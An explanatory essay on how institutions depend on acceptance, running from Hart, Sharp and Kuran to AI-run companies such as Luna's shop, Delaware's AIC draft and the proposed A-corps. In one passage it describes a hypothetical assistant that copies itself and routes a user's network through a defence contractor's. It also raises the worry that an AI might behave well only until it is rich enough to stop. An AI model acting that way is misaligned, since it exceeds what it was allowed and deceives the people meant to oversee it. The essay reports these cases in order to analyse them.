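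Han overstates his case, though, when he counts money among the things that a dictatorship maintains without genuine acceptance. The citizen who despised Stalin still took roubles for his work and regarded his neighbours as married, much as people do anywhere. People probably accept most institutions in a dictatorship in this ordinary way. The hard cases are the regime itself and whatever exists only because the regime commands it, like the general's levy.

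### What officials must accept and citizens need only obey

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traces a chain of legal authority like the one that runs from the American president back to the Constitution. In England, the chain ends at the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart called this the rule of recognition, the basic rule that officials use to identify all other law. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he says this rule is neither valid nor invalid, just as the standard metre bar in Paris is neither the correct length nor the wrong one. The rule exists only because courts, officials and others use it.

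Hart thought two conditions were together necessary and sufficient for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the laws that the basic rule identifies, and officials must accept that rule, along with the rules for changing laws and deciding cases, as common standards for their work. Citizens may obey "from any motive whatever", including fear and inertia, and Hart supposed that a great many had no general idea of what makes a law valid. A judge, however, must treat the basic rule as binding on every judge and regard a colleague who ignores it as making a mistake. If some judges followed Parliament purely as a personal policy, and did not object when others followed the general, the courts would eventually issue contradictory orders and there would no longer be a single legal system.

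Hart allowed that in an extreme case only the officials might accept the legal system. He thought such a society would be "deplorably sheeplike", and that the sheep might end up in the slaughterhouse, but that it would still have law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* describes the basic rule as a custom of officials that the broader community need not share.

This answer handles Han's cases better than Searle's own does. The general's levy is law if judges and tax inspectors treat his decrees as the source of law and most companies pay, whatever Owen thinks of the general. The officials don't have to admire him either. Hart says later in the book that officials may accept a system out of habit, long-term self-interest or a wish to do what others do.

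There is a reason why the officials' acceptance carries so much more weight. If Owen rejects the levy and refuses to pay, the system has a name for what he has done and people whose job it is to deal with him. His refusal is an offence under the general's law, and the law survives it. If the judges reject the general's decrees, nobody is left to call their refusal an offence and make the charge stick. Citizens who want to obey no longer know which orders count. (Hart never had to ask whether an official could be anything other than a human being.)

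Rhodesia's white-minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965, and Britain declared that government illegal. Rhodesia's judges held their posts under the constitution the government had just overthrown, but they stayed on the bench. In 1968 the Privy Council in London, until then the country's highest court of appeal, ruled that the regime's detention orders had no legal force. Two Rhodesian judges resigned, but the others declined to follow the ruling and soon recognised the regime as the lawful government. About 95 per cent of the population was black and had never had a real say in any of this. In practice, Rhodesia's law was what the remaining judges applied, until a guerrilla war and international sanctions led the government to negotiate in 1979.

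Officials' acceptance is not enough to sustain a legal system, because Hart's other condition, general obedience, can fail too. His examples of how this happens include revolution, enemy occupation and plain banditry. The courts may keep sitting for a time, perhaps in exile, and issue orders that have no effect in the territory. He thought no one could say exactly when a legal system ends, since people may still hope to restore it. After the Russian Revolution, some émigrés went on claiming property under the inheritance law of the tsars.

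### From voluntary servitude to the general strike

Writers have long argued that mass disobedience can bring down any ruler. Around 1552, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie wrote in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant is only one man, who relies on his own subjects to spy and use force for him. He argued that they do not have to attack the tyrant, because he would fall like a statue without its pedestal if they stopped supporting him.

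La Boétie conceded that people often have to obey force, as the Athenians did under the Thirty Tyrants. He also described how a tyrant gains helpers. Five or six men influence the tyrant directly, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand hold posts under the six hundred, and so on until many people have something to lose if he falls. The support of these people matters most. They roughly correspond to Hart's officials, but La Boétie describes them as acting out of greed and doesn't mention common standards.

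In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), David Hume observed that the governed always have the greater force, so that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. Hume divided opinion into a belief that the government serves people's interests and a belief that it has a right to rule. He argued that fear could not be the foundation of government because one man's bodily strength does not reach far. Subjects fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his threats, and those others cannot all be acting from fear of him alone. This is a good argument, but it shows only that a ruler needs the guards' opinion on his side.

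Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1970) distinguishes power from violence more sharply. She defines power as the ability of people to act together, so it belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together. Violence relies on implements. She thought that violence could destroy power but never create it, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers who act together on his behalf. The one development she named that could change this was robot soldiers, which would let one man kill whomever he pleased without anyone's support. She also doubted that disobedience would work everywhere. Gandhi succeeded against Britain, but she thought the same strategy against Stalin or Hitler would have ended in massacre and submission.

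The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a method. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) begins from the claim that no ruler has power in his own person. It comes from six sources, and other people supply them all. Applied to the general, they look like this:

| Source of power | Who supplies it | How they could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People who think he has a right to command | Denying in public that he is the lawful ruler |
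| Human resources | Everyone who obeys or helps him | Staying away from work, parades and barracks |
| Skills and knowledge | Engineers, tax inspectors, bank staff | Striking, or working slowly on purpose |
| Intangible factors, such as habits of obedience | Parents, teachers, clergy | Teaching that people may disobey |
| Material resources | Companies such as Northgate Bread, railway and dock workers | Refusing to pay the levy or move goods |
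| Sanctions | Police, soldiers, judges | Refusing to arrest, shoot or convict |

Sharp listed several reasons why people supply these things: habit, fear, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference, and a lack of confidence that they could do anything else. None of these makes obedience automatic. Even a person threatened with prison can choose prison over obeying, so the threat works only on people who would rather obey. People who change their minds about obeying can withdraw their cooperation, and Sharp catalogued 198 ways of doing so, from mock funerals to general strikes and parallel governments.

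The ruler will normally respond with repression, which makes him more dependent on the police and the army. If they beat or shoot people who are plainly not fighting back, some bystanders may join the resistance and some of the ruler's own supporters may begin to doubt him. Sharp called this political jiu-jitsu, because the opponent's force works against him. If the movement keeps going, the ruler may be persuaded, bargain, or lose the means to refuse its demands. In later work Sharp added a fourth possible outcome, the collapse of the regime.

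Critics such as the social scientist Brian Martin, in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), have objected that the theory separates rulers from subjects and explains little about structures in which most people are partly both. La Boétie's pyramid is one such structure. A simpler difficulty is that a ruler needs somebody's cooperation, but not necessarily that of the people he oppresses. A regime that lives on oil revenue can do without most of its taxpayers, and one that wants to drive a minority off its land needs nothing from that minority. The soldiers in the Soviet-led armies that crushed the Prague Spring in 1968 did not depend on Czechoslovaks for pay or orders.

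Han asks how the Chinese army could succeed in Beijing in 1989 if acceptance had been withdrawn. The case of Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army and refused to lead it into the capital, suggests part of an answer. The authorities removed him, a court martial sent him to prison, and his troops went in under other officers. Xu had withdrawn his acceptance, but too few other officers did the same to stop the operation.

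### Why people go on obeying a regime they hate

Xu's refusal also shows how much depends on whether others refuse at the same time. The order would have failed if every commander had refused on the same day, but no commander could know what the rest would do. Searle noticed that individuals typically feel powerless even though, on his theory, all political power comes from them. He thought this was why revolutionaries work so hard to create a rival "we", such as class consciousness or student solidarity. Solidarity may help, but people who feel it can still be unsure whether anyone else will act.

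The economist Timur Kuran attributed the uncertainty to preference falsification, his term for expressing in public a preference that one does not have. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he supposed that everyone living under a dictatorship weighs the risk of being punished for open opposition against the discomfort of living a lie. The risk falls as more people join the opposition, and the discomfort varies from person to person. Each person joins once the opposition is large enough that the discomfort outweighs the risk. Until then, a loyal subject and a furious one behave the same way, so neither the regime nor its opponents can tell how much support the regime has.

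Václav Havel had described the same condition in communist Czechoslovakia. His greengrocer puts a sign in the window urging the workers of the world to unite, without thinking about the slogan, because shopkeepers who don't display one get into trouble. On Havel's account, as Flynn relates it, people did not have to believe the official claims, but they had to act as though they did, and by doing so they constituted the system. Each sign also gave everyone else a little more evidence that the system still held.

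*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how little it may take to tip such a situation. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

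If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but no one joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

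Real thresholds do not line up as neatly as in that example, so Granovetter also tried a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds cluster fairly closely around the average, at most about six people end up rioting. As he spread the thresholds out, the number of rioters hardly changed until the standard deviation reached about 12.2, when it jumped from six to nearly 100, even though the average threshold was still 25. So even if we knew exactly how much people hated the general on average, we could not tell from that whether he was about to fall.

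East Germany in 1989 fits this account well. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the large security forces gathered there did not fire. A week later the crowd was well over 100,000, and within a month the Berlin Wall was open. Kuran cites a survey from the following year in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it.

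The case is also a problem for Searle, who said that the key element in the collapse of communism was that large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance. Many East Germans had privately stopped accepting the regime years earlier, yet it had survived. Acceptance could instead mean going along in practice, but then its withdrawal was the collapse itself and cannot explain it. The main change in 1989 was in what people expected one another and the soldiers to do, especially after Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet tanks would not come. This explanation is closer to Guala and Hindriks's equilibrium theory than to Searle's theory. Still, the new expectations could bring down the regime only because so many people privately wanted it gone.

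### Counting campaigns

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested the consent theory in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article that became a book in 2011. They used 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win a territory's independence. They left out reform movements and protests too small to count as mass campaigns. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it achieved its full aim within a limited time and had clearly contributed to the result.

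Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute most of the difference to the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active participants, some 150,000 more than the average violent one, because people who would never take up arms may still join a strike. Large and varied crowds also include the relatives and neighbours of officials, and campaigns did much better when soldiers and police defected. But none of the few nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded. The consent theory should predict roughly this result, because a government can often hold a region without much help from its residents.

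The 53 per cent figure warrants caution. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week never grows large enough to enter the data, which probably makes nonviolence look more successful than it is, although guerrilla bands that the army wipes out early are missing too. People may also choose peaceful methods where the regime already looks weak. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for factors such as regime type and state strength, but nobody has a good measure of how weak a government looked to its opponents at the time. Success also means only that the campaign reached its goal, so the Iranian revolution of 1979 counts as a nonviolent success.

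The label "nonviolent" is also applied too loosely. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley point out that Egyptians burned police stations during the 2011 uprising, which most accounts call peaceful. They also found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004. This finding weakens the case for strict nonviolence as a tactic more than it weakens the idea that regimes fall when enough people stop cooperating, because rioters have also stopped cooperating.

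The success rate has since fallen sharply. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the data to 2019 and found that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at 8 per cent. Max Fisher reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 that the rate for mass protest movements in the early 2020s appeared to have halved again, to about one in six. That figure covers only a few years, so a handful of cases could shift it.

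Chenoweth offers several explanations. Campaigns have become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Governments have learned from one another how to divide movements and watch them online. Movements also now rely more on street demonstrations, which they can organise quickly through social media, than on strikes and boycotts, which take longer to prepare. In Sharp's terms this last change is serious, because a march shows how many people object to the general but doesn't stop them working for him or stop Owen paying the levy.

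Chenoweth had earlier noticed that no campaign in the original data failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Activists adopted this as a rule, but it only described past cases, and Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. More than 6 per cent of the population took part in Bahrain, but the monarchy survived with the help of Saudi troops and of security forces recruited partly abroad, so most of the people whose cooperation it needed were not among the protesters.

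In August 2024, after weeks of protest in which Bangladesh's security forces killed hundreds of people, the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for fifteen years, fled the country the next day. The protests were essential to her fall, but the generals' decision determined when she left.

### Money that outlived its issuer

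In all of these cases, people stop accepting something that their rulers want to keep. The reverse happened with two currencies, which people kept using after their issuers had abandoned them.

Before 1990 Iraq bought its banknotes from a British printer that used Swiss-made plates, and Iraqis later called the notes "Swiss dinars". When United Nations sanctions cut off the supply, Saddam Hussein's government began printing its own notes, badly and in enormous quantities. In May 1993 it announced that the old 25-dinar note would no longer be legal tender and gave people a short time to exchange it. Most people in the Kurdish north, which Baghdad no longer controlled, had no chance to do so. They went on using the old notes for ten years, although Baghdad had disowned them and no central bank backed them.

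The Swiss dinar held its value fairly well because nobody could print more of it, whereas Saddam's government kept printing its own notes, which contributed to inflation of hundreds of per cent a year. When the occupation authorities replaced both currencies in late 2003, they gave one new dinar for each Saddam dinar and 150 for each Swiss one. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, noted in a lecture, *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (2004), that the Swiss dinar rose against the dollar as war approached. He took this as a sign that people expected a future government to honour the notes. If he was right, users were relying partly on that government and not only on one another.

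Somalis had less reason for such hopes. Their government collapsed in January 1991 and the central bank closed, but people kept paying for food and bus fares in Somali shillings. Unlike the Kurds, they had no protection against new notes, and warlords and businessmen soon began ordering shillings from printers abroad. The economist William Luther describes in *The Monetary Mechanism of Stateless Somalia* (2015) how the shilling lost value until a 1,000-shilling note, worth a few American cents, bought little more than it cost to print and import another. At that point forgery was no longer profitable, and the shilling's value roughly settled. The International Monetary Fund later estimated that about 98 per cent of the shillings in circulation were counterfeit.

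People generally knew this and took the notes anyway. In Searle's formula, the rule had been that paper from the central bank counts as money. Without a central bank, Somalis came to accept any paper that looked enough like its notes. They did not meet to agree on the new rule, and nobody with authority declared it. Luther's explanation is that everyone already used the shilling, so each trader had good reason to expect the next one to take it. This is the sort of convention Guala and Hindriks describe, with the old design as the signal. It worked for small purchases, while larger business moved to dollars.

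Users could keep these currencies going because spending a note involves only a buyer and a seller, and each can check that the other will take it. Other institutions depend more on officials. If the general fled and his central bank shut, Ruth's flour merchant could keep accepting notes with the general's face on them for years. But if the courts shut too, Northgate Bread's limited liability would protect Ruth's house only if the company's creditors chose to leave it alone.

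## Where does human recognition enter an institution that AI systems run?

An AI agent named Luna has managed Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, since it opened in April 2026. (An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, with little supervision.) Luna does most of what Owen does at Northgate Bread. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, signed a three-year lease and left Luna to choose the shop's concept, stock, prices and staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also deals with suppliers and customers, while human attendants greet visitors and restock the shelves.

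Andon Market's website describes the shop as "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner", but Luna legally owns nothing. Andon Labs holds the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that it formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the shop was running at a loss in September. Since Luna cannot own money, someone else has to cover the losses.

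In August, Luna had to deal with a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The worker's contract was with Andon Labs, so although the headlines said an AI had fired a human, a message from Luna could end the contract only if Andon Labs treated the message as its own.

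The landlord, the workers and the bank can therefore all deal with Andon Market as they would with any other shop that a company owns, without having to recognise anything new. That would change if Andon Labs withdrew and left Luna in charge of a company with no people behind it.

### A company that nobody owns

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system yet has legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Air Canada claimed something similar for its website chatbot after it misinformed a customer about fares, arguing that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and held the airline liable.

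Companies already have legal personhood, so an AI system that could control one might not need its own. Rhee (2025) explains in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that American corporations must have human managers, whereas other firms may have a legal person, such as another company, as their manager. The most flexible of these is the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners (members) can arrange its management almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

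The law professor Shawn Bayern saw that the flexibility of LLC law might allow a company with no human members. A person founds an LLC as its only member, writes an operating agreement that requires the company to follow the output of a piece of software, and then resigns. If the company survives her departure, the software controls a legal person that can hold property and sign contracts. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that some of them let the operating agreement override this rule. Where the agreement can't override it, two LLCs might each become the other's only member. He defended the idea in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

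Bayern's company would not require anyone to accept AI-run companies specifically. People accept company law in general, and on Searle's account that is enough to cover cases they have never thought about. But in practice a judge decides which cases the general rule covers, and could hold that the legislature meant the operating agreement to govern relations among people, not to replace them. Until a court rules, it is unclear whether existing law already grants this status or only seems to.

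The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki called for bans on companies controlled by algorithms. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that they would be useful mainly for crime and could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. A state that refused to recognise such companies would achieve little if its courts and banks still accepted those from states that recognised them.

A few US states have passed laws for something similar, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Its rules and funds sit in software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and its participants usually vote with digital tokens. Wyoming and Tennessee let DAOs register as legal entities. These laws let software do much of a manager's work, but the token holders are normally people or companies that people own.

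PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) describes *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that an unregistered DAO could count as a general partnership, where each partner can be personally liable for the firm's debts. By declining to treat the DAO as a separate person, the court exposed the people behind it to liability, much as the Canadian tribunal left Air Canada to answer for its chatbot. Bayern's company might have no people behind it who could be held liable.

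### Delaware's draft

Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so its company law affects businesses well beyond the state. In June 2026 a Delaware state committee proposed a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for it publicly in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay founded Norm Ai, the firm leading the state's work with industry on the plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that autonomous software will do business whether or not the law provides for it, and that without a legal form it will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, whereas a company gives an injured party somebody to sue.

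The proposal had not reached the legislature by 19 November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce it in 2027, and to pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber. It would create only a trial, in which each company could test its business for up to 24 months, supervised by a committee that the Secretary of State chairs. The whole programme would end after 30 months.

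*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026) gives people a larger part than the phrase "AI-run company" suggests. Every AIC must have exactly one member, either a human or a Delaware company, and during the trial only companies may apply. The member chooses the AI agent, signs the official filings, and puts in enough cash to keep the AIC solvent and above a minimum set by the Secretary of State. If the agent stops working, the member must run the business until it appoints a replacement, which it must do within 30 days. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, which rules out Bayern's method. One AIC may not be the member of another, but the draft does not require a company that serves as the member to have human owners.

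Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. But under the June text, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. The agent could sign a contract with a flour merchant, but if the merchant failed to deliver, somebody acting for the member would have to decide whether to sue.

In return, the member gets limited liability, so it does not owe the AIC's debts if the AIC had adequate capital at the time. It loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. If the money runs short, creditors can enforce the member's duty to put in more. The draft also presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. Legislators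 would thus settle what the agent counts as knowing and intending, so a court could hold the company responsible without deciding whether software can know or intend anything.

The draft lets an AIC test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, an AIC could not run Andon Market, because a person who walks in to buy a candle is an individual. This may be a drafting oversight, since the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do.

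Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the official who would run the scheme co-wrote the case for it with the founder of the firm building it. Delaware also has a financial interest, since taxes and fees on companies bring in more than two billion dollars a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would greatly benefit that revenue. Many of the records that AICs submit would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The state could therefore have good reasons of its own to recognise AI-run companies, while the public had little means of judging how those companies behaved.

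### Argentina's bill

In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill that would replace the country's 1972 company law and create a "non-human corporation". AI agents or robots would operate it, and human shareholders would be optional. Milei argued in the *Financial Times* that such companies cannot exist without limited liability, because AI systems use their own judgement in unpredictable conditions. He compared the change to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602.

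*Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two roles reserved for people in a bill that was before Congress in early July. Even the most autonomous type of company, modelled on a DAO, needs a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

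The promoter is responsible for the company while it is being set up. The representative's job continues after that, but it is to act for the company, not to pay its debts. If a company without shareholders ran into trouble five years later, its creditors might be able to claim only its own assets. Delaware's member, by contrast, has to keep the company funded for as long as it exists. Milei has also said that companies must disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately profit from or control them. That rule is hard to apply to a company without shareholders.

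### Using companies to count AI systems

Both proposals start from a business that wants an AI manager, whereas *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from a victim who cannot tell which AI system caused the harm. In its example, a man lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' AI systems, and some of those bring in more agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then several of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the one that approved the connection.

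In such a case, the law would have to trace the act to a human who may be responsible, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. It would also have to identify, among many copies and helpers, a lasting unit with consistent goals that it could usefully punish or reward. They call this thick identity and think the law needs it because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. Similarly, when a shop assistant commits a crime that no manager could have prevented, fining the shop does little, and the law punishes the assistant.

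One proposal is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which human beings own and AI systems run. A public registry lists the owners, whose losses are normally limited to what they have invested. The AI systems run the A-corp with a private cryptographic key, which works like a signature that nobody else can forge. The owner gives this key to an AI manager, which can issue weaker keys to other agents. One key might allow purchases of up to $100, and another might only allow an agent to read certain files. Banks and suppliers check each key against the registry. Anything done with a valid key counts as the A-corp's act, even if the agent that used it was meant to do something else.

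Arbel and colleagues argue that incentives are one of two pressures that would turn an A-corp into a coherent unit, so nobody would have to work out how many agents it contained or what goals each had. An AI system needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, and the A-corp holds them. A manager that gave broad powers to an agent with different goals could lose everything. For example, an agent instructed to book a flight to Istanbul might let an agent booking one to Copenhagen compare taxi fares, but it would be foolish to hand over the budget. Courts could also take the A-corp's money to compensate victims, so its managers would have a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not they cared about the law.

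The second pressure is selection. Some managers will trust the wrong agents, and their A-corps will waste money and run out of computing power. The A-corps that survive will tend to be those whose agents work together, much as competition eliminates badly run firms. For any of this to happen, AI systems only need to act as though they were pursuing goals and take account of what would stop them. They don't need to have feelings or fear punishment.

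The argument gives a good reason to expect A-corps to be coherent, but a weaker reason to expect them to behave well. A company that harms people and is never caught keeps its money, so selection will not remove it. Arbel and colleagues consider the related fear that an AI system might behave well only until it was rich enough to stop. They reply that courts could at least see and seize an A-corp's wealth, and that other A-corps would have an incentive to defend an orderly market. The second reply assumes that the other A-corps would not do better by misbehaving too.

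They also concede in a footnote that an AI manager may gain nothing by managing well, because the human owners of a prosperous A-corp may pay themselves its assets as dividends. They suggest that owners might let a successful manager spend part of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Some owners might do this, but others would surely prefer to keep the money.

Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, objects that legal personhood would let a firm set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail when things go wrong. He also doubts that taking money from an AI system amounts to punishing it. Brakel works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly warns that creating new legal entities could bring "responsibility without retribution, a personhood without persons",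 and adds that software already makes trades for people without being a legal person. These objections are strongest against making an AI system a person in its own right. An A-corp would have human owners on a public register, and courts could still make them pay if they had committed fraud or given it too little capital. But where the owners had done nothing wrong, a victim whose losses exceeded the A-corp's assets would bear the rest.

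Arbel and colleagues do not expect the market alone to bring this about. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has no chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer has a motive not to check. The researchers therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents that act in public to be registered and businesses to verify the registration. A key would then have power because banks, suppliers and courts treated it as the A-corp's signature. Cryptography can prove which key signed a payment but cannot make anybody treat the payment as the A-corp's, so in Searle's terms the key would have a status function.

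### Bans and opinion polls

Several American states have passed laws that deny personhood to artificial intelligence. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment, and North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would do the same and also bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers.

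A ban on AI personhood would not by itself stop an AI from running a company, because the company is the legal person and the AI is only its manager. Delaware's draft complicates this slightly by counting the AI agent as a "person" wherever that word refers to the manager. A Utah court could probably ignore that definition and treat an AIC like any other out-of-state company. Ohio's bill much more directly targets the role that Delaware's draft would create.

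Most Americans seem to share the states' reluctance. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll by Noble Predictive Insights and the Center Square in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool under human control. Only 11 per cent said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

These figures concern rights for AI systems, so they don't show that people refuse to accept AI-run companies. A voter could oppose such rights and still be content to buy candles from a shop that Luna manages. Searle counted going along with an institution as accepting it, and people can go along with one without forming a view on who or what is in charge. If AI-run companies become common, they will probably depend more on whether people buy from them than on what people tell pollsters.

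### Seven points of recognition

Suppose that Ruth's bakery is in Delaware and that the draft has become law. Northgate Bread wants to sell to cafés, so it becomes the member of a new company, Crumb AIC. Crumb's AI manager takes orders, buys flour and plans the deliveries, and a driver takes the bread round. Here is who has to accept Crumb's status, and how they would probably do it with the technology that businesses and officials use now:

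| Who | Person or software? | What any software goes by | What refusal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | People admit Crumb to the trial; officials and their systems then file its papers | The law's conditions for a valid filing | Crumb would not exist as a company |
| Bank | Staff decide on an unusual account; software handles most payments | The register, identity checks and the bank's own rules | Crumb could try another bank, but could hardly trade if all of them refused |
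| Court | A judge | Software may manage the files but does not decide the case | Crumb could not enforce its contracts or rely on having debts separate from Northgate Bread's |
| Supplier | A person opens the account; software often accepts the orders | The account and the credit limit | The flour merchant might want cash in advance or a guarantee from Northgate Bread |
| Customer | A café owner, or the café's ordering software | The café's list of suppliers | Crumb would lose a sale but keep its status |
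| Employee | The driver | Software may plan shifts and pay wages under the contract | The bread would not arrive unless Crumb found another driver |
| Tax office | Software sends bills and records payments; officials deal with disputes | The tax category that the law gives an AIC | Crumb could lose its good standing, and officials might look to Northgate Bread for the tax |

The registrar's decision involves the most people. Six of the committee's ten voting members would have to approve the trial, and the members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or people they send in their place. The steps after that require much less thought. The Secretary of State must file Crumb's papers if they are in order and Crumb has paid the fee. The bank's staff might think hard about their first AIC, then less as they see more of them, until they hardly think about it at all by the fiftieth.

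The software in the table mostly applies a status that people have already granted. When Crumb pays for flour, the bank's system checks that the account is open, the key is valid and the balance is large enough. In Epstein's terms, these are the grounds, the facts that make this particular payment Crumb's. Legislators, judges and bankers have set the conditions that the system checks for. If Delaware repealed the law and the bank changed its rules to match, the same software would reject the payment.

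The software still matters. A clerk who objected to AI-run companies could hesitate over Crumb's payment, ask a colleague or lose the form, but a payment system with no rule against such companies lets the payment through. Anyone who wants the bank to refuse Crumb has to persuade the people who write its rules. Otherwise, the bank keeps accepting Crumb without anyone having to act.

Some refusals also have wider effects than others. If one café refuses to buy from Crumb, Crumb's legal position stays the same, and if the driver quits, Crumb can advertise for another. A few people in the right posts, like Hart's officials, can do far more. If the judges declined to recognise AICs as separate companies, a loan to Crumb might become a loan to Northgate Bread, and Ruth's bakery could lose its oven over a contract that nobody there had read. The driver could still deliver the bread the next morning,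 but who owed whom would change, as it did for the participants in the DAO.

A tax office has less discretion, because the law specifies how to classify a company. Under the draft, Delaware would treat an AIC as a partnership for state taxes and its member as a partner, and would charge the AIC $1,000 a year. An AIC that fell behind could not sue in the state's courts until it paid, and after three unpaid years the Secretary of State would have to cancel its certificate. These penalties would depend only on how much the AIC owed and for how long, so no official would need to form an opinion of Crumb.

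Some AI systems already do more than look up a status. Luna chooses which suppliers to deal with, without being given a list of the right answers. Suppose the flour merchant also uses an AI agent, which offers Crumb thirty days' credit because Crumb has always paid on time. The merchant has authorised the agent to make such decisions, and the courts would hold the merchant to the terms. But no person has decided to trust Crumb, and the register records only that Crumb exists. The agent has treated Crumb as a company that will pay its debts, which is roughly what the bank manager did when she lent Owen the money for an oven.

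## Can an AI system accept an institution?

When the flour merchant's AI agent gives Crumb thirty days to pay, it behaves as if Crumb were a company that can owe money. It is harder to say whether the agent also accepts that Crumb is a company. If it does, people are no longer the only ones whose acceptance helps keep Crumb in existence. Searle would have said that the agent does not accept that Crumb is a company. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

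Searle set out his case against thinking computers in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), long before his main books on institutions. Together, his two theories give the following argument:

1. An institutional fact exists only if a group accepts it, and this acceptance is a form of collective intentionality.
2. Only a being with intentionality of its own can take part in collective intentionality.
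3. A computer does not get intentionality of its own by running a program. Its symbols mean something only to the people who program it and use it.
4. So AI systems, which are computers running programs, cannot accept anything, and an institution that they run exists only for people.

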